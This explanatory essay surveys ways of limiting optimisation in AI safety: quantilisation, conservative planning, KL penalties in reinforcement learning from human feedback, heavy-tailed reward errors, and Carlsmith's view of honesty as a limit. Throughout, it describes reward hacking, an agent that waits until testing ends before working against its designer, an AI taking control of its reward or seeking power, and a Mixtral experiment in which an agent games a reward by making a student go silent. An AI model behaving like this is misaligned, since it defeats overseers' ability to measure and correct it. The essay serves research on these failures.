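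Testing with a weaker search can give false reassurance. In the opening example, a search over 100 candidates goes well 99 per cent of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that different failures of this sort tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. Failures in which something works against the designer are the hardest to observe early, partly because it would have a reason to wait until testing was over.

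### Staying near familiar actions

Yudkowsky proposed conservative planning as a companion to conservative concepts. Besides producing an ordinary burrito, the system would prefer to make it in an ordinary way, by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building a nanomachine. It could look for a plan with few unusual steps, or find the best plan and show people its unusual steps. This might limit the damage from other mistakes. If a flawed measure of side effects allowed a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, that plan would probably include taking stars apart, which is an unusual way to make cars. But the system would then be searching for the best plan that counts as ordinary, and a powerful search could also find mistakes in its concept of an ordinary plan.

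Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search by a fixed amount. It starts with a distribution P over actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to P. The probability of choosing action x is

P(x)/q

if x is in the best fraction, and zero otherwise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that also covers ties at the cut-off, dividing the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to P.

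No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If terrible actions make up one in 10,000 of P and q is 1 per cent, the system chooses one at most 1 per cent of the time, even if they all outscore everything else. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are terrible. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Choosing the "best" apple by a flawed measure could mean choosing the rotten one.

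The same limit applies to excellent actions. If only one person in a million would think of a brilliant solution, the system will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning and is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Risk can also compound over long tasks if the system quantilises each step separately. With ten steps and q = 0.5, a particular bad sequence can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under P. Applying q once to whole plans avoids this, but then P has to describe how people would carry out entire plans. *Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions would come from.

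### Reward models and the KL penalty

Developers of language models face a practical version of the problem. They train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this with a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the original model's answers. They trained models on the proxy and measured how far each moved from the original. The real reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the real reward as a roughly quadratic function of distance from the original model. For example, if the gain in real reward at distance d is d(1 − 0.1d), it peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10.

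Fitting the system more closely to the reward does not fix this. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a hypothetical brain-like AI whose training gradually shapes its motivations to match a reward function. If the motivations match too closely, they also match the function's errors. An AI rewarded for human approval might then force people to approve.

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if all of them give it. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, but don't eliminate it. Models trained on the same human judgements can share errors, which checking for agreement won't catch.

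The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Developers who fine-tune on example answers use one to limit what else the model learns, but in reinforcement learning the aim is mainly to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, base policy)

where the base policy is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, maximising the reward alone leads the model to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. With the penalty, the ideal policy gives answer x a probability proportional to

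π₀(x) × e^(U(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is its probability under the base policy and U(x) is its reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose every sound answer receives a reward of 1, and one answer in 10,000 under the base policy is bad but receives 5. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives a bad answer about 0.5 per cent of the time. If bad answers receive 10 instead, this rises to 45 per cent. Doubling β then lowers it to 0.9 per cent, but also halves the reward's effect on the log-odds between any two answers, including good and mediocre ones. How well the penalty protects against bad answers therefore depends on how unlikely they are under the base policy and how far the reward model overrates them. Two theoretical papers from 2024 show how each of these factors can undermine this protection.

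### When the trusted policy is an imitation

A language model's base policy is a model that predicts what people write, not a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why the difference matters. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that takes the action equally often incurs no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

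Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives each n-bit hypothesis a weight of 2^(−n). One hypothesis is that the person behaves as they always have. Another is that they will do so until some event E first happens, then do whatever earns the most reward. If the extra instructions needed to write down the second hypothesis add 30 bits, an invented figure, it starts with about one billionth of the first's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data about the person from before then can reduce that fraction.

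The agent can wait for E and then follow the second hypothesis. The total KL divergence over the rest of its life is at most about 30 bits, however long that is and however harmless the people in the training data were. The bound is lowest when both E and the reward function are simple to describe. In this case, the imitator's preference for simple hypotheses, which was supposed to regularise it, keeps the dangerous hypothesis available.

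More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. The recent one is probably harder to describe. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe KL budget hardly increases with more data.

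The theorem shows that an agent can get near-maximal reward with only a small regularisation penalty, but not that doing so is harmful. To conclude that it is harmful, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward is imperfect, that only unsafe strategies, such as taking control of the reward, come close to the maximum, and that the agent is clever enough to find one. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis, which no real system can do, and they present it as an ideal of careful reasoning, not as a description of current models.

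They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's part in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) over the whole conversation.

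An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation contains a lot of it. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated Mixtral's own teaching better in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents.

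A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy would do with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably closer to the base policy than to the people the base policy imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose, so a low average penalty per word doesn't rule out a large change in behaviour.

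The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies being simple, but silence is simple for reasons other than earning a high reward. The result also comes from six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of its plausible hypotheses about the person, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take that action. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL penalty based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person's actual policy. Computing the imitator exactly is impractical.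 Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble as a substitute unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant hypotheses.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find a failure that can occur even when the base policy is perfectly safe. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

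Suppose the chance of an error larger than t under the base policy is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A new policy can raise the average reward by about 10 or more by making errors above t occur with probability 10/t. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the tail is light. The KL divergence is then:

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL, light tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
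| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | about 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in reward with almost no penalty by producing ever rarer answers with ever larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the base model, because it almost always answers much as the base model would.

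They also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. But the error and the true value don't seem to be independent in practice. Even errors that average zero at every level of true value don't guarantee this result. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right and makes errors, in both directions, only on mediocre ones. The highest scores may then all belong to mediocre answers, so selecting for them gains nothing.

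Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so exploiting such texts would not be worthwhile. They couldn't rule out that a stronger search would find something worse. Gao's group saw real reward fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true value were not independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

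Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can create another error. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to make an enormous profit rather than a large one.

### Other penalties and shorter horizons

A different measure of distance might do better than KL divergence, but some do worse. Total variation distance, for example, adds up the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited by this distance raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the base policy imitates the person perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least excludes anything the base policy never does.

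The chi-squared divergence detects the change that the KL divergence misses in the table. It is the average, under the base policy, of the squared ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, minus one. Between the two thresholds it rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. In general, the increase in average error can't exceed the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the errors, so a tight limit on the divergence keeps the increase small whenever that variance is finite. But such a limit also discourages good answers that the base policy rarely gives.

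In 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw and others proposed comparing the situations that two policies reach instead of the actions they take. If a driver on a cliff road turns the wheel slightly more than usual, the action barely changes but the car ends up somewhere very different. Kwa and colleagues note that this comparison would have the same problem with heavy tails if it used KL divergence.

Another method shortens the agent's horizon instead of weakening its search. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards the first step for the final result, the agent may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Farquhar and others (2025) train the agent using an overseer's approval of each step instead of outcomes beyond a limited horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking, including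 in a test-writing task like this one. The agent can still exploit mistakes in the overseer's judgement of a single step.

### Concepts as limits and concepts as targets

Carlsmith argues that a concept need only withstand the optimisation a system actually applies to it, and that developers don't have to build systems that maximise concepts such as "paperclip". He is replying to claims such as Yudkowsky's that nobody could build even a paperclip maximiser on purpose, because its search would end at objects that it counts as paperclips but people don't. On this view, having the system ask people whether something is a paperclip would only move the problem to edge cases of "ask" and "yes".

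In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most cat-like image possible. A classifier can recognise cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours, but producing the most cat-like image probably requires a much closer match. He wants honesty to work like recognition. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

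This helps most when the errors in the limit are unrelated to what the system is maximising. Suppose an AI looks for the most profitable of 10,000 plans that its concept of honesty allows, and an average of one in every 10,000 allowed plans is actually dishonest. If dishonest plans are no more profitable than honest ones, the AI will choose a dishonest plan in about one in 10,000 searches. If dishonest plans are always the most profitable, it will choose one in 63 per cent of searches, as before, even though it is searching only for profit.

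Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, usually called the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI pursues a long-term goal and developers block one harmful route to it, the AI may find a similar route that the block doesn't cover. An AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty could still look for a way to seize power without lying. Its concept of lying might also stop applying if it came to describe the world in new terms. An absolute prohibition creates a different problem, because an AI that must avoid even the slightest risk of lying may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith therefore favours a strong but finite aversion to lying, which a large enough gain could still outweigh.

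Carlsmith would also reduce the number of harmful routes by restricting what the AI can do. Blocking 990 of 1,000 routes helps little when any of the remaining ten would work just as well, but restrictions may be enough if the AI has only a few routes to begin with and could fail at each. He is more hopeful about this for AIs of intermediate ability, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.
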